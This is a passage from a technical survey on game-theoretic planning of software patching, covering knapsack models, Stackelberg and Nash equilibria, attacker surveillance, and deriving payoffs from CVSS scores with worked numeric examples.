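When hours or bundles rule out the coverage shortcut, a program can still find the optimum without listing every patch set. It solves the game with a few sets, then checks whether any other set would do better against the attacker's current mixture. If so, it adds that set and solves again. The solution is optimal once no other set would do better.

In the example with patches that take four, one and one hours, suppose the list starts with only A. The saboteur then attacks B every time. The company's best reply within four hours is to patch B and C, so the program adds that set. In the solution to the new small game, the company patches A with probability 0.625 and otherwise patches B and C, while the saboteur attacks A with probability 0.375 and otherwise attacks B. Against the saboteur's mixture, patching A saves 0.375 × 10 = 3.75 on average, and patching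 B and C saves 0.625 × 6 = 3.75. No other set that fits into four hours saves more, so the program stops after two rounds. This also proves that no plan can have an average loss below 3.75 against that mixture.

Finding a better set of patches at each round is a knapsack problem, in which one chooses the items with the greatest total value that fit within a weight limit. Here the weight of a patch is the hours it takes, and its value is the probability of an attack on that flaw times the loss the patch prevents. The knapsack problem is NP-hard in general, but if durations are in whole hours, standard dynamic programming solves it in time proportional to the number of flaws times the number of hours in the budget.

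Xu proves that in every security game with one attack, a fast way to find the defender's best reply gives a fast way to solve the whole game, and if the best reply is hard to find, so is the equilibrium. The difficulty therefore depends on the type of constraint, not on the payoffs or on whether the game is simultaneous or leader-follower.

Xu's fast method is mainly a theoretical guarantee, while adding sets one by one can take many rounds. *Modelling Network Resilience* (2026), which applies this second procedure to attacks on networks, notes that it may not finish in polynomial time but can be efficient if only a few pure strategies matter. In that game, finding a best reply is NP-hard for either player.

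Bai and colleagues adapt the procedure to keep plans simple. Their algorithm, which is called Patching but is unrelated to software patches, stops after a fixed number of sets. In each round it looks for a set that protects the targets the current mixture defends worst. On several large real-world datasets, mixtures of only five pure strategies did far better than the best single one and were often close to the optimum. A security team could plausibly choose at random among five standard work plans, but it could not manage a new plan every week from a list of trillions.

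### General-sum games without a shortcut

The methods above may not apply to models whose payoffs depend on more than whether the attacked flaw was open. The alternatives are general algorithms that find a Nash equilibrium from the full table of payoffs.

Support enumeration involves guessing which actions each player uses, solving for the probabilities that make each player indifferent among those actions, and checking that no probability is negative and no unused action would have a higher payoff. The calculation for the thief in the previous section was one step of this kind, with the guess that both sides used both actions. With ten actions on each side there are about a million pairs of guesses, and with twenty about a trillion.

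The Lemke-Howson algorithm is usually faster. In an equilibrium, every action is either unused or a best response. The algorithm starts from an artificial point where nobody plays anything, so this condition holds for every action. It then drops the condition for one action and moves through neighbouring strategies, with at most one action violating the condition at a time, until all actions satisfy it again. The algorithm always reaches an equilibrium, though in bad cases the number of steps grows exponentially. Korzhyk notes that finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is PPAD-complete. An equilibrium always exists, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

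In *A Non-Zero-Sum Game Model for Optimal Cyber Defense Strategies*, the running time of a solver that places honeypots on a network grew exponentially with the network's size. Heuristics made the growth roughly linear, and on a network of four machines they changed the defender's probabilities by no more than 0.02.

Patching games with one attack per period rarely need these methods. Clanin and Bhattacharya report that in such games the defender's optimal strategy as leader is also part of a Nash equilibrium, as long as the defender can leave any patch out of any plan. ORIGAMI's coverage figures therefore also apply to the simultaneous game.

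| Game | How the work grows |
|---|---|
| Equal patches, one attack | With *n*² for ORIGAMI, or in proportion to *n* log *n* or *n* for later variants |
| Specialised staff, one flaw per job, one attack | Polynomial |
| Bundles of up to two flaws, interchangeable staff | Polynomial |
| Bundles of three or more flaws | NP-hard |
| Patches of different lengths | NP-hard, but quick in practice if lengths are in whole hours |
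| Equal patches, several attacks at once, simultaneous choice | With *n*² |
| Equal patches, several attacks at once, defender commits first | NP-hard |
| Any two-player game, from the full payoff table | Exponential in the worst case for known methods |

### Knapsack models of patching

The knapsack problem also appears in work specifically about patching. In *Reducing Attack Surface by Learning Adversarial Bag of Tricks*, Goohs, Mier and colleagues (2022) give each vulnerability a hazard score, such as its CVSS score, and a cost, which is a fixed amount for preparing the patch plus an amount for each machine patched. The defender chooses how many machines to patch for each vulnerability so as to remove as much hazard as possible within the budget.

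This is an optimisation and not yet a game, since the attacker in the model picks vulnerabilities in proportion to their hazard scores and does not react to patches. In the example with four hours, the knapsack solution is to patch A, which removes 10 of harm, because patching B and C together removes only 9. A team that does this every period loses 6 to a saboteur who has noticed. Ranking by harm removed per hour, a common rule of thumb, does worse. It puts B and C first, at 6 and 3 per hour against 2.5 for A, and the team loses 10 to the same saboteur.

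Goohs and colleagues tested their method on simulated networks of 400 machines and 600 vulnerabilities with random scores and costs. It removed more hazard than patching at random, and its advantage was greatest when budgets were small. This is a weak test because the method maximises the same hazard score that the comparison measures, and random patching is an easy baseline to beat. A ranking by severity would have been a harder one. Goohs and colleagues acknowledge that if the scores are inaccurate, the defender may do no better than patching at random.

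They therefore propose learning the scores from investigations of past attacks. In a simulation with 200 vulnerabilities, of which the attacker used 58, the estimate came close to the attacker's true preferences after about 75 observed attacks (a similarity of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match). But the simulated attacker's preferences never change. If a saboteur adapts to the defender's patching, the attack record will reflect that patching, as in the two-flaw game, where most successful attacks came through the lesser flaw.

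### Adversarial Knapsack

Some attackers have the budget for several exploits at once, which can reverse the advice to randomise. Suppose the company with losses of 10, 6 and 3 installs two patches, the saboteur attacks two flaws, and their damage adds up. Under the equal-risk plan, each attack gains the saboteur 1.67 on average, for a total of 3.33. If the company always patches A and B, the saboteur gains 3 from C, the lowest total the company can achieve. If the saboteur can attack every flaw and patches take equal work, ranking by severity is optimal, because the company loses whatever it has not patched.

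*Adversarial Knapsack and Secondary Effects of Common Information for Cyber Operations* (Goohs, Savin and colleagues, 2024) models a game in which the attacker and the defender each have a limited budget. The model was inspired by capture-the-flag contests, in which teams patch their own machines and attack each other's. The attacker picks a set of exploits and the defender a set of patches, and each exploit or patch uses its own amount of that player's budget. The game is zero-sum, and the attacker collects the value of every exploited flaw that the defender left unpatched.

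With *N* flaws, each side has up to 2ᴺ plans, and the paper treats an exact solution as infeasible to compute. A best response is much easier to compute. The attacker sets the value of every patched flaw to zero and solves an ordinary knapsack problem over the rest. The defender does the same, but sets the value of every flaw the attacker does not attack to zero.

Public scores such as CVSS let each side solve the other's problem, and Goohs and colleagues argue that this encourages second-guessing. A defender who expects the attacker's best plan changes plans, and the attacker can foresee that too. Goohs and colleagues follow this chain by computing one best response after another. Because the number of plans is finite, the chain must eventually repeat, and it generally did so within a few steps in dozens of simulated networks with 100 machines and 70 vulnerabilities.

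They also suggest that each side treat the other's frequencies over the cycle as a forecast and solve a knapsack problem for the best plan against it. Doing this once can miss the equilibrium. In the game with losses of 10 and 6 and one patch, the chain cycles through four steps, and the saboteur attacks A in half of them. The company's best plan against that forecast is to patch A every time. If the saboteur then switches to B, the company loses 6, compared with 3.75 at the equilibrium. Textbook fictitious play repeats the process many times, with each player responding to the average of the other's past play, and in zero-sum games those averages converge to an equilibrium.

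Their other use of the cycle is sounder. In one simulated network, they compared all the plans in the chain. One attacker plan was sure to capture at least 40 machines, and one defender plan was sure to lose no more than 43. The chain contains a best response to each plan in it, so both figures hold against every possible plan, not only those in the chain. Randomising could therefore have reduced this defender's losses by at most three machines, or 7%, compared with 37.5% in the two-flaw game. This is one network with randomly generated costs, and the paper does not sample such networks widely. The result does fit the example with two attacks, though. When an attacker can use many exploits at once, hiding which flaws are open may matter much less than closing the right ones.

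## What a randomised patching plan means, and what the attacker can see

The plans in the last two sections are lists of probabilities, and their value depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker may know nothing about a company's patching plan, know the probabilities in it, or know exactly which patches are on the machines today.

### An attacker who knows the odds

The thief gains 4 from flaw A and 12 from flaw B, while the company loses 10 through A and 6 through B and can install one patch. When neither side sees the other's plan, the company patches A with probability 0.25, the thief attacks A with probability 0.375, and the company loses 3.75 on average. In a second version of the game, the thief learns the company's probabilities before choosing a flaw, but not which patch the company installed this time.

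| Probability of patching A | Thief's gain from A | Thief's gain from B | Thief attacks | Company's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 3.04 | 2.88 | A | 7.60 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 3 | Either | 7.50 or 1.50 |
| 0.26 | 2.96 | 3.12 | B | 1.56 |
| 0.35 | 2.60 | 4.20 | B | 2.10 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 6 | B | 3 |

At 0.25, the company's loss depends on a choice that makes no difference to the thief. At 0.26, the thief prefers B and the company loses 1.56. By moving its plan one percentage point and letting the thief know, the company cuts its loss by more than half. The thief also earns slightly more, 3.12 instead of 3.

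The usual solution for games of this kind is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The leader picks the plan that is best for it, given that the follower will respond with whatever is best for the follower. If the follower is indifferent, it takes the option that suits the leader. Theorists adopt this tie-breaking rule because without it there may be no best plan. Here, the company does better the closer it gets to 0.25 from above, but at exactly 0.25 its loss might jump to 7.5. With the rule, the company's solution is 0.25 and its loss is 1.5.

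In a zero-sum game, announcing the odds neither helps nor hurts the company, because two attacks that are equally good for a saboteur are equally bad for the company. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) explains why announcing them doesn't hurt the company in general-sum games either. The company can always announce the odds it would have played in a Nash equilibrium. Every attack the thief used in that equilibrium is still a best response, so the company does at least as well as before if the thief breaks ties in its favour. Announcing a single patch carries no such guarantee, because the attacker then knows exactly what is left unpatched, just as a player who announces Rock lets the opponent choose Paper.

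Like the tram operator, the company has to stick to the randomised plan it committed to, even though it would rather patch B every time once the thief is sure to attack B. A script that makes the random draw and that managers cannot overrule would help.

### Why the same plan works when nobody is watching

The company's probability is 0.25 whether or not the thief knows the plan. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues prove the general rule that Clanin and Bhattacharya report in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2011). If the attacker strikes one target and the defender can leave any target out of any schedule, then every plan that is best for a defender who commits is also a Nash equilibrium plan.

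The proof starts with the simultaneous game and makes it zero-sum by replacing the company's losses with the thief's gains. It then rescales the thief's attack frequencies, multiplying each by what the patch saves the company and dividing by how much the patch reduces the thief's gain. In the example, 0.375 and 0.625 become 0.75 and 0.25. Against the rescaled frequencies in the new game, the company ranks its plans exactly as it did against the original frequencies in the original game. In a zero-sum game, the company's equilibrium plans are those that minimise the thief's best payoff, so the same is true of the original game. In the example, that minimum is 3.

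Suppose a company commits to a plan that leaves the thief more than the minimum. For instance, it might patch A 10% of the time and B 70%, and leave its staff idle otherwise, which gives the thief 3.6 from either flaw. The company could then raise its coverage of every flaw the thief likes best, while keeping those flaws the most attractive. It would lose less whichever of them the thief attacked, so the original plan was not the best. To make this adjustment in general, the company has to reduce its coverage of some flaws without changing its coverage of others, which is why the condition on schedules is needed.

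Bundled updates violate the condition. Korzhyk and colleagues construct a game with one guard and two pairs of targets, in which the guard must cover a whole pair at once. Only one target in the first pair harms the defender if attacked, and the attacker does not want to attack the second pair. A defender who moves at the same time as the attacker always covers the first pair, and the attacker strikes the harmful target. A defender who can commit covers the first pair only half the time, which makes the harmless target just attractive enough to draw the attack.

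The result also fails when the attacker can strike several targets. In another of their examples, the defender has one resource, the attacker strikes two of three targets, and the payoffs are as follows.

| | Flaw 1 | Flaw 2 | Flaw 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's loss if open | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Company's loss if patched | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker's gain if open | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Attacker's gain if patched | 1 | 0 | 0 |

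Patching flaw 1 saves the company almost nothing, but it makes the flaw much less attractive. If the company commits to a plan the attacker can see, it patches flaw 1 two times in three and each of the others one time in six. All three flaws are then equally attractive, the attacker uses flaws 2 and 3, and the company loses 5. If the attacker cannot see the plan, patching flaw 1 no longer deters them, so the company never does it. The attacker then always uses flaw 1 and one of the others, and the company loses 12.5. With several attacks, a team has to know whether attackers can see its plan before choosing one.

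Korzhyk and colleagues tested how often this matters by generating 1,000 random ten-target games for each of many settings. The committed plan fell outside every Nash equilibrium in fewer than 6% of games with one attack and bundles of two or three targets, but this happened much more often with two or three attacks.

Korzhyk and colleagues also model a defender who is unsure whether the attacker can observe the plan and assigns a probability to that. A plan that is best for a committed defender and also belongs to a Nash equilibrium remains an equilibrium plan whatever that probability is. For example, if the thief has an even chance of knowing the odds, the company still patches A one time in four and expects to lose about 2.6. In the leader-follower version, the thief also needs to know only the company's probabilities, whereas in the simultaneous game it would have to know how much the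 company loses from each break-in.

### When the favourable tie is out of reach

The company could steer the thief to B because it could patch A slightly more and B slightly less. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) shows that a defender may be unable to make such an adjustment when each resource covers a bundle of targets. In an example adapted from that paper, one update repairs three flaws. The attacker gains 1, 2 and 3 from them respectively if they are open, and loses the same amounts if they are patched. If the company installs the update half the time, the attacker's expected payoff from each flaw is zero. The strong Stackelberg solution assumes that the attacker then picks the middle flaw, which would give the company a payoff of 50.

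But no nearby plan makes the middle flaw the attacker's single best target. Installing the update a little less often makes the flaw worth 3 the best target, and installing it a little more often makes the flaw worth 1 the least bad one. The company can therefore count on a payoff of 0, not 50. It does better to install the update nine times in fourteen and steer the attacker to a fourth flaw that has its own patch, for a payoff of about 8.8.

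Guo and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if the defender can leave any target out of a schedule, provided that the attacked target has some coverage. Otherwise it is common. In ten sets of random games with 400 to 800 targets, the standard solution overstated the payoff the defender could secure in 18% to 38% of games, and the defender could have guaranteed a higher payoff with another plan in 4% to 14%. Each schedule covered 24 to 42 targets, which would be extreme for most software, but a monthly operating system update can repair dozens of flaws at once.

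Even when a defender can make the adjustment, the result may be fragile. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that if the payoffs of a leader-follower game are drawn at random, the leader's best commitment is almost always either a pure strategy to which the follower has a single best reply, or a mixed strategy to which the follower has another reply that is equally good for the follower but worse for the leader. This result does not apply to zero-sum games.

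In the thief game, if the company patches A with probability 0.26, the thief gives up only 0.16 by attacking A instead of B, but the company's loss rises from 1.56 to 7.4. A slightly careless thief could attack A, and so could one who values A at 5 instead of 4. The company can guard against this by patching A with probability 0.35. It then loses 2.1, and the thief stays with B as long as it values A at less than about 6.5.

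The thief also has to know the odds, and Xu points out that many attackers do little surveillance or cannot observe the defender's choices. In *Security Games with Limited Surveillance*, An, Kempe and colleagues study attackers who see only a limited number of those choices. Suppose that the company faces a similar pair of flaws every month, and the thief looks at the last ten months of patching and treats the observed frequencies as the true odds. It will attack B if the company patched A in at least three of those months. If the company patches A with probability 0.26, it will have patched A fewer than three times about half the time. The thief then attacks A, and the company loses 7.4 on average. The company's overall expected loss is 4.46, which is more than the 3.75 it would expect to lose if it ignored the thief's preferences and patched A with probability 0.625. Against this thief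 it should patch A with probability of about 0.43, for an expected loss of just under 3.

An attacker's limited surveillance is much less of a problem when the two sides' interests are directly opposed. *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal against Diligent Attackers* proves that in zero-sum security games, a defender who plans for a perfectly informed attacker does almost as well as possible against one who has gathered a reasonable number of observations. A company that is unsure what attackers want or know therefore has a good reason to use the zero-sum plan, though it gives up the chance to influence their choices.

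### What a patching probability could mean

Read literally, a coverage of 0.625 means that before each round of patching the team draws a random number between 0 and 1 and patches A if it falls below 0.625. Three-eighths of the time, the team will leave A, the worse flaw, open. If a break-in follows, the head of security will have to explain to the board that the patch was chosen at random. In equilibrium, A and B are equally good choices against the attacker's mixture, so on any given day the team has no reason to prefer the draw to its own judgement. The draw is useful only because it stops the attacker from predicting the team's choice.

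The probability could instead represent a share of staff time, with five hours in eight going to A. This makes sense for work whose benefit builds up hour by hour, such as reading logs or tuning a spam filter. It makes less sense for a single patch, since doing five-eighths of the installation work usually gives no protection.

A probability in the plan could also mean a share of machines. Suppose that both flaws are on each of the company's 1,000 laptops and there is time for one patch per laptop. The team patches A on 625 of them and B on 375. If the damage is proportional to the number of laptops left open, an attack through either flaw causes damage of 3.75. The company gets the equilibrium result every time, without drawing lots or keeping the plan secret. But if one open laptop lets the attacker into the whole network, splitting the patches is dangerous, because both flaws are always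 open somewhere.

Finally, the number may describe what the attacker believes. John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that a mixed equilibrium can arise among players who never randomise, if each has small reasons that the others cannot see. A team might patch B first because the database engineer is on holiday next week, but to an outsider the choice looks random. But nothing makes the attacker's belief equal 0.625. If most companies patch by CVSS score, an attacker will assume that A is already closed.

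An attacker's belief could come to match the defender's plan if the defender builds a reputation for a particular mixture. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) describes this as the usual argument for letting defenders commit. It works for a defender who makes the same kind of choice many times in view of the same opponents.

### Dividing administrators' time

*Game Theory Meets Information Security Management* (Fielder, Panaousis and colleagues, 2014) bases its model on the staff-time reading. The model describes a company with more targets than its few system administrators can look after. A target is a piece of hardware that gives access to some of the company's data. Each target has a baseline level of defence when nobody gives it extra time, and a higher "best practice" level, which includes having every patch installed. In the paper's illustration, an unattended spam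 filter stops 60% of junk mail and a well-tended one stops 90%.

Each administrator can bring one target up to best practice. A pure strategy assigns the administrators to targets, so two administrators and four targets allow six assignments. A mixed strategy sets how often the defender uses each assignment. The attacker picks one target without seeing what the administrators do, so the players move simultaneously.

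Fielder and colleagues use the rescaling argument of Korzhyk and colleagues to show that the defender's Nash strategy is also a minimax strategy, meaning that it keeps the attacker's best payoff as low as possible. They conclude that the defender's solution is optimal whatever the attacker does. This holds in their tests, where the attacker always gains 20% of what the company loses, because a game with payoffs in a fixed proportion becomes zero-sum when they are rescaled. It does not hold for all general-sum games. In the thief game, patching A with probability 0.25 limits the thief's gain to 3, but the company can lose 7.5. Patching A with probability 0.625 limits the company's loss to 3.75.

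Some of these games have several equilibria. Fielder and colleagues choose the one that gives the defender the best total payoff across all targets, ignoring how likely an attack on each target is. They first simplify the payoff tables with singular value decomposition, which keeps the main patterns in a table and discards the rest. With ten targets and two administrators, this cut the computing time from 204 seconds to 0.1 and changed the defender's payoff by less than 0.2%. The coverage methods in the previous section would need only ten figures for the same game.

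The test case is an online shop with eight or ten targets and one to three administrators. A break-in costs between $10,000 and $3 million, depending on the target. An attack succeeds half the time against baseline defence and a fifth of the time against best practice. Fielder and colleagues drew 100,000 simulated attacks per run, using two attack distributions from real statistics, one from the website Hackmageddon and one from Verizon's 2013 breach report. They compared the equilibrium with three other ways of dividing the time:

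- Uniform, which gives every target the same share.
- Weighted, which gives each target time in proportion to its importance.
- Acceptable Coverage, an optimisation method that allows for uncertainty about the attacker's payoffs.

The equilibrium plan reduced average damage by about 15% to 50% compared with the uniform plan, and by about 7% to 25% compared with the weighted one. Acceptable Coverage did 2% to 3% better than the equilibrium plan with eight targets and one administrator, but the equilibrium plan did 5% to 8% better with ten targets and three administrators.

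In the ten-target shop, apparently none of this came from randomising. The most valuable target costs $3 million if breached, and an attack on it does $600,000 of damage on average even with full protection. The next most valuable costs $750,000, and an attack on it does $375,000 when nobody protects it. So, as in the two-flaw game with a poor patch, the attacker chooses the top target whether or not it is protected, and the equilibrium is to protect it all the time. Any further administrators go to the next most valuable targets because of how Fielder and colleagues choose among equilibria. Their plan for this shop is therefore just a ranking by value, and the test shows that ranking targets this way beats spreading time evenly.

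The simulated attackers also never react to the defence. When attack frequencies are fixed, some pure strategy is always at least as good as any mixture, so this kind of test cannot show the benefit of being unpredictable.

Fielder, Panaousis and colleagues later applied the mixture to security controls instead of staff, in *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment* (2016). A company can implement each control at several levels, and a small game for each control finds the best mixture of levels. A knapsack calculation then chooses which of these solutions to buy within the budget. In their case study, this combination gave a better security guarantee than a knapsack model that used only pure strategies. They also argue against putting every control into one large game, because its solution gives poor guarantees.

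### A patch stays installed

Airport police can send their dogs to a different terminal every morning because each patrol protects a terminal only while the dogs are there, whereas a patch protects a machine until someone removes it. A company that has flaws A, B and C and can apply one patch a month will fix all three within three months, so it can randomise only the order.

The order still matters. Suppose flaws A, B and C carry losses of 10, 6 and 3, and a saboteur attacks once a month without learning from earlier attempts. If the company patches A, then B, then C, the saboteur gains 6 in the first month, 3 in the second and nothing in the third, for a total of 9. Now suppose the company patches A first with probability 0.625 and B first otherwise. In the second month it patches the other of these two with probability 5/9 and C with probability 4/9. This gives the equal-risk coverage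 for one patch in the first month and for two patches in the second. The expected total loss is 3.75 + 1.67 = 5.42, about 40% less.

A saboteur who can tell whether the first attack worked will know which flaw the company patched first. The company should then choose its second patch as if starting a new game with the two remaining flaws. This holds the total to 5.87, still well below 9.

Because patches last, the idea of committing to a randomised plan fits patching less well than it fits patrols. Someone who watches an airport for a month sees guards choose among the same terminals thirty times and can estimate the odds. A company doesn't patch the same flaw repeatedly, so an attacker can learn its habits only by comparing how it treats different flaws, which are never quite alike. A security team can credibly announce a rule, such as the deadlines in BOD 26-04, but such rules usually contain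 no randomness. Work that staff can move from one day to the next, such as monitoring, is more like a patrol.

### An attacker who can see the patches

Many programs announce their version number to anyone who connects, and an attacker can often test for a flaw directly. If the saboteur can scan for unpatched flaws before choosing an attack, randomising gains the company nothing. With losses of 10, 6 and 3 and one patch, its best plan is to patch A every time and lose 6.

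It would also have to give up the old lottery. When the draw picks A, the saboteur sees this and takes 6 through B. When it picks B, the saboteur takes 10 through A, which makes the average 7.5. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) gives the general reason. If the attacker sees the result of the draw, the defender's payoff is an average of the payoffs from its fixed plans, which cannot be better than the best of them.

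| Plan for one patch per machine | Loss if the saboteur cannot see the patches | Loss if it can |
|---|---|---|
| Patch A everywhere | 6 | 6 |
| Draw between A and B, with 0.625 on A | 3.75 | 7.5 |
| A on 62.5% of laptops and B on the rest, damage proportional to open laptops | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Same split, one open laptop gives the full loss | 3.75 | 10 |

The table assumes that a saboteur who cannot see the patches tries one exploit on one laptop. Of the mixtures in the table, only splitting patches across machines still works if the saboteur scans the machines first, and only when damage is proportional.

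Randomising can still help because the attacker's scans are imperfect. An outsider cannot easily examine a machine deep inside the network, and some Linux distributions repair a flaw without changing the version number that the program displays. If the saboteur learns the true state with probability *s*, the lottery's expected loss is 3.75 + 3.75*s*, compared with 6 for always patching A, so the lottery is better as long as *s* is below 0.6. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) studies this situation for physical targets, where an insider or a last look before the attack may reveal part of the day's guard allocation. It finds that working out the defender's best reply, a routine step in solving these games, becomes NP-hard.

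Scanning also takes time and can reveal an intruder. An, Brown and colleagues include these drawbacks in the attacker's decision in *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution*. Whether the attacker scans before or after obtaining an exploit may matter more. An attacker who has to build an exploit before looking for victims must guess which flaws will still be open when it is ready. Unpredictable patching can make building one less attractive, even if a later scan reveals everything. Unpredictability does nothing against an attacker who scans first and then picks a ready-made exploit.

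Seeing today's patches may help an attacker predict tomorrow's. Vorobeychik, An and Tambe (2012), in *Adversarial patrolling games*, study attackers who observe where a patrol is now and work out where it can go next. Similarly, if a company always patches in the order A, B, C, an attacker who sees that A is patched and B is not knows that C will stay open longer than B.

### An attacker who can try everything

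An attacker with many exploits and no reason to save effort can skip scanning and try each one. If the first successful break-in gives it everything it wants, the company loses the value of its worst open flaw, which is 6 once it has patched A. If the damage from each break-in adds up, the company loses the value of every open flaw and, as in the previous section, does best to choose the patches that remove the most damage.

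Exploits are rarely free, however. Suppose each one costs the saboteur *k*, and the saboteur uses every exploit whose expected gain is greater than *k*. The company can then protect a flaw completely by making it unprofitable to attack, which takes a coverage of 1 − *k*/*v*ᵢ. This is the equal-risk formula with the attacker's cost in place of λ. With one patch and losses of 10, 6 and 3 for flaws A, B and C, the company does best to deter attacks on A and use any remaining coverage on B.

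| Cost of each exploit | Coverage of A and B | Company's loss | Loss if it always patches A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 8.4 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 7.8 | 9 |
| 3.5 | 0.65, 0.35 | 3.9 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0 | 6 |

When an exploit costs 1 or 2, the ranking is nearly as good as the best plan, so a team facing an attacker with cheap exploits loses little by ignoring game theory. The advantage of randomising grows as exploits become more expensive relative to the damage they do. These figures are for a saboteur who cannot see which patch the company has installed. If the saboteur can see it, the company is back to patching A every time, which prevents all loss only when an exploit costs at least the 6 the saboteur would gain from B.

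The exploit cost at which an attacker gives up on a flaw also depends on the patching rule. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, one of two flaws never qualifies for a list of known exploited vulnerabilities. The attacker drops that flaw at the lowest cost when defenders patch by published score, and at the highest when defenders put evidence of exploitation first, because those defenders are busy with the flaws on the list.

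## Where the payoff numbers come from

The company's potential losses of 10 from flaw A and 6 from flaw B are invented. A real team has to estimate them, along with what an attacker gains from each flaw and pays for each exploit.

### Payoffs from CVSS scores

CVSS is a natural starting point because the scores are public and free. Maghrabi, Pfluegel and Fathima Noorji (2016), in *Designing utility functions for game-theoretic cloud security assessment*, argued for using it to build utility functions, the formulas that turn outcomes into payoffs. Maghrabi, Pfluegel and colleagues (2017), in *Improved software vulnerability patching techniques using CVSS and game theory*, found the Nash equilibrium of a game with CVSS-based payoffs and used it as a patching strategy. They built the strategy into CAESAIR, a tool for analysing reports of security incidents, and argue that it works if both players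 are rational.

The attributes in a CVSS record divide fairly neatly between the two players. Impact metrics describe what a successful attack does to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data, which suggests a figure for the defender's loss. Exploitability metrics describe how hard the attack is: whether it works over a network, how complex it is, and whether the attacker needs a login or a user's help. They suggest a figure for the attacker's cost or chance of success. In version 3.1, for a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component,

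impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)(1 − *z*)),

where *x*, *y* and *z* are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each worth 0, 0.22 or 0.56. Exploitability is 8.22 times the product of four weights, one for each exploitability metric. The base score is the sum of the two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10.

Suppose flaw A lets anyone on the internet shut down the online shop, with no loss of data. It has an impact of 3.6 and an exploitability of 3.9, for a base score of 7.5. Flaw B lets an outsider copy the customer database, but only under unusual conditions. It has the same impact but an exploitability of 2.2, for a base score of 5.9. A modeller could turn these figures into losses in several ways. The last column below gives the company's average loss under each, if the true losses are 10 for A and 6 for B and the attacker is a saboteur who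 knows the company's odds of patching each flaw.

| Figure used as the loss | A | B | Probability of patching A | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.50 | 5 |
| Base score | 7.5 | 5.9 | 0.56 | 4.40 |
| Impact × exploitability | 14.0 | 8.0 | 0.64 | 3.82 |
| True loss, in thousands of euros | 10 | 6 | 0.625 | 3.75 |

All three CVSS plans beat always patching A, which loses 6. But the good result in the third row is luck. CVSS gives a closed shop and a stolen database the same impact because the score does not depend on what the company sells or whose data it holds.

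### From severity to money

Ranking flaws by severity only requires getting their order right, but a mixed strategy depends on the ratios between their losses, which the CVSS formula does not specify. Suppose two flaws score 10 and 6, and each extra point doubles the loss. The flaw that scores 10 then does 16 times as much damage as the other, and the company should patch it 94% of the time, rather than the 62.5% implied by the raw scores.

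Adding impact and exploitability in the formula is also a problem, because an expected loss is a probability multiplied by an amount. A flaw that gives total control of a machine scores 6.0 even if the attacker must be physically present, already have an administrator's login and get a user's help with a complex attack. A flaw that leaks a little data to anybody on the internet scores 5.3. Multiplying impact by exploitability instead would score the leak nearly eight times higher than the first flaw.

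The base score is also the same whether the software runs on the payroll server or on a screen in the lobby. Ghani, Luna and Suri argue that managers with limited budgets need quantitative assessments of vulnerabilities to lower their expected losses. A team can calculate the expected loss from an open flaw by multiplying the probability that an attack on it works by the cost of a successful attack. If the shop earns €2,000 an hour, an outage lasts ten hours and an attack on A works half the time, the expected loss is €10,000. If a stolen database costs €30,000 in legal and notification work and an attack on B works one time in five, the expected loss is €6,000.

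The probability in this sum should be the chance that an attack succeeds once somebody tries it. EPSS is the wrong source for it, because EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to go after a flaw, which the game is supposed to work out. A team that puts the EPSS figure into the payoff assumes that the attackers' choices are fixed before planning starts. Network models sometimes use the time an attacker needs to get in instead of a probability, as the next section describes.

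Patches also have costs. Suppose that installing the patch for A closes the shop for an evening and costs 2, while the patch for B costs nothing. The company should still patch A with probability 0.625. Patching A costs the same 2 whichever flaw the saboteur attacks, so the two attacks are still equally harmful at that probability. The company's total expected cost rises from 3.75 to 5, and in equilibrium the saboteur attacks A half the time instead of three times in eight. The company's probability of patching A changes only if the patch costs more than 10, the full damage it prevents, in which case the company should never install it.

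### Getting one loss wrong

Suppose the true losses are 10 from A and 6 from B. The company estimates B correctly but enters a different figure, *v*, for A. It patches A with probability *v*/(*v* + 6). The saboteur knows the true losses and the company's patching probabilities.

| Estimated loss from A | Probability of patching A | Actual average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 5.45 |
| 7.5 | 0.56 | 4.44 |
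| 10 | 0.625 | 3.75 |
| 15 | 0.71 | 4.29 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 4.62 |
| 40 | 0.87 | 5.22 |

Coverage changes slowly with the estimate, and an error of 50% in either direction adds less to the loss than giving up randomising would. Underestimating A, the worse flaw, does more harm than overestimating it. Halving the estimate adds 1.70 to the loss, while doubling it adds 0.87. Overestimating A can never raise the loss above 6, which is what the company loses by always patching it, whereas ignoring A leads to a loss of 10. A team unsure how bad its worst flaw is should therefore lean towards the higher figure.

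With more flaws, a change in one estimate can also change which flaws get any coverage. Flaw C, in the booking system, gets none if its loss is 3 and the company has one patch. It gets coverage only if its loss exceeds 3.75, the expected loss from an attack on either A or B when C is left unpatched. At a loss of 5, the company should patch C one time in seven and cut its coverage of A from 0.625 to 0.57 and of B from 0.375 to 0.29.

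Mistakes about the attacker can do more damage than mistakes about the company's own losses, as in the earlier example where the thief values A at 5 instead of 4.

### An attacker who would rather not work

Attackers don't disclose their costs, so researchers have to infer them from what attackers do. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* does this for mass attackers, who want to infect many machines regardless of who owns them.

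In the model, each machine vulnerable to an attacker's existing exploits earns the attacker revenue *r* per unit of time. Owners patch at a constant rate *μ*, so the number of vulnerable machines shrinks exponentially. A new exploit costs *C* to develop. Keeping an old exploit in use costs almost nothing, because software can disguise the malware again in minutes whenever antivirus programs start detecting it.

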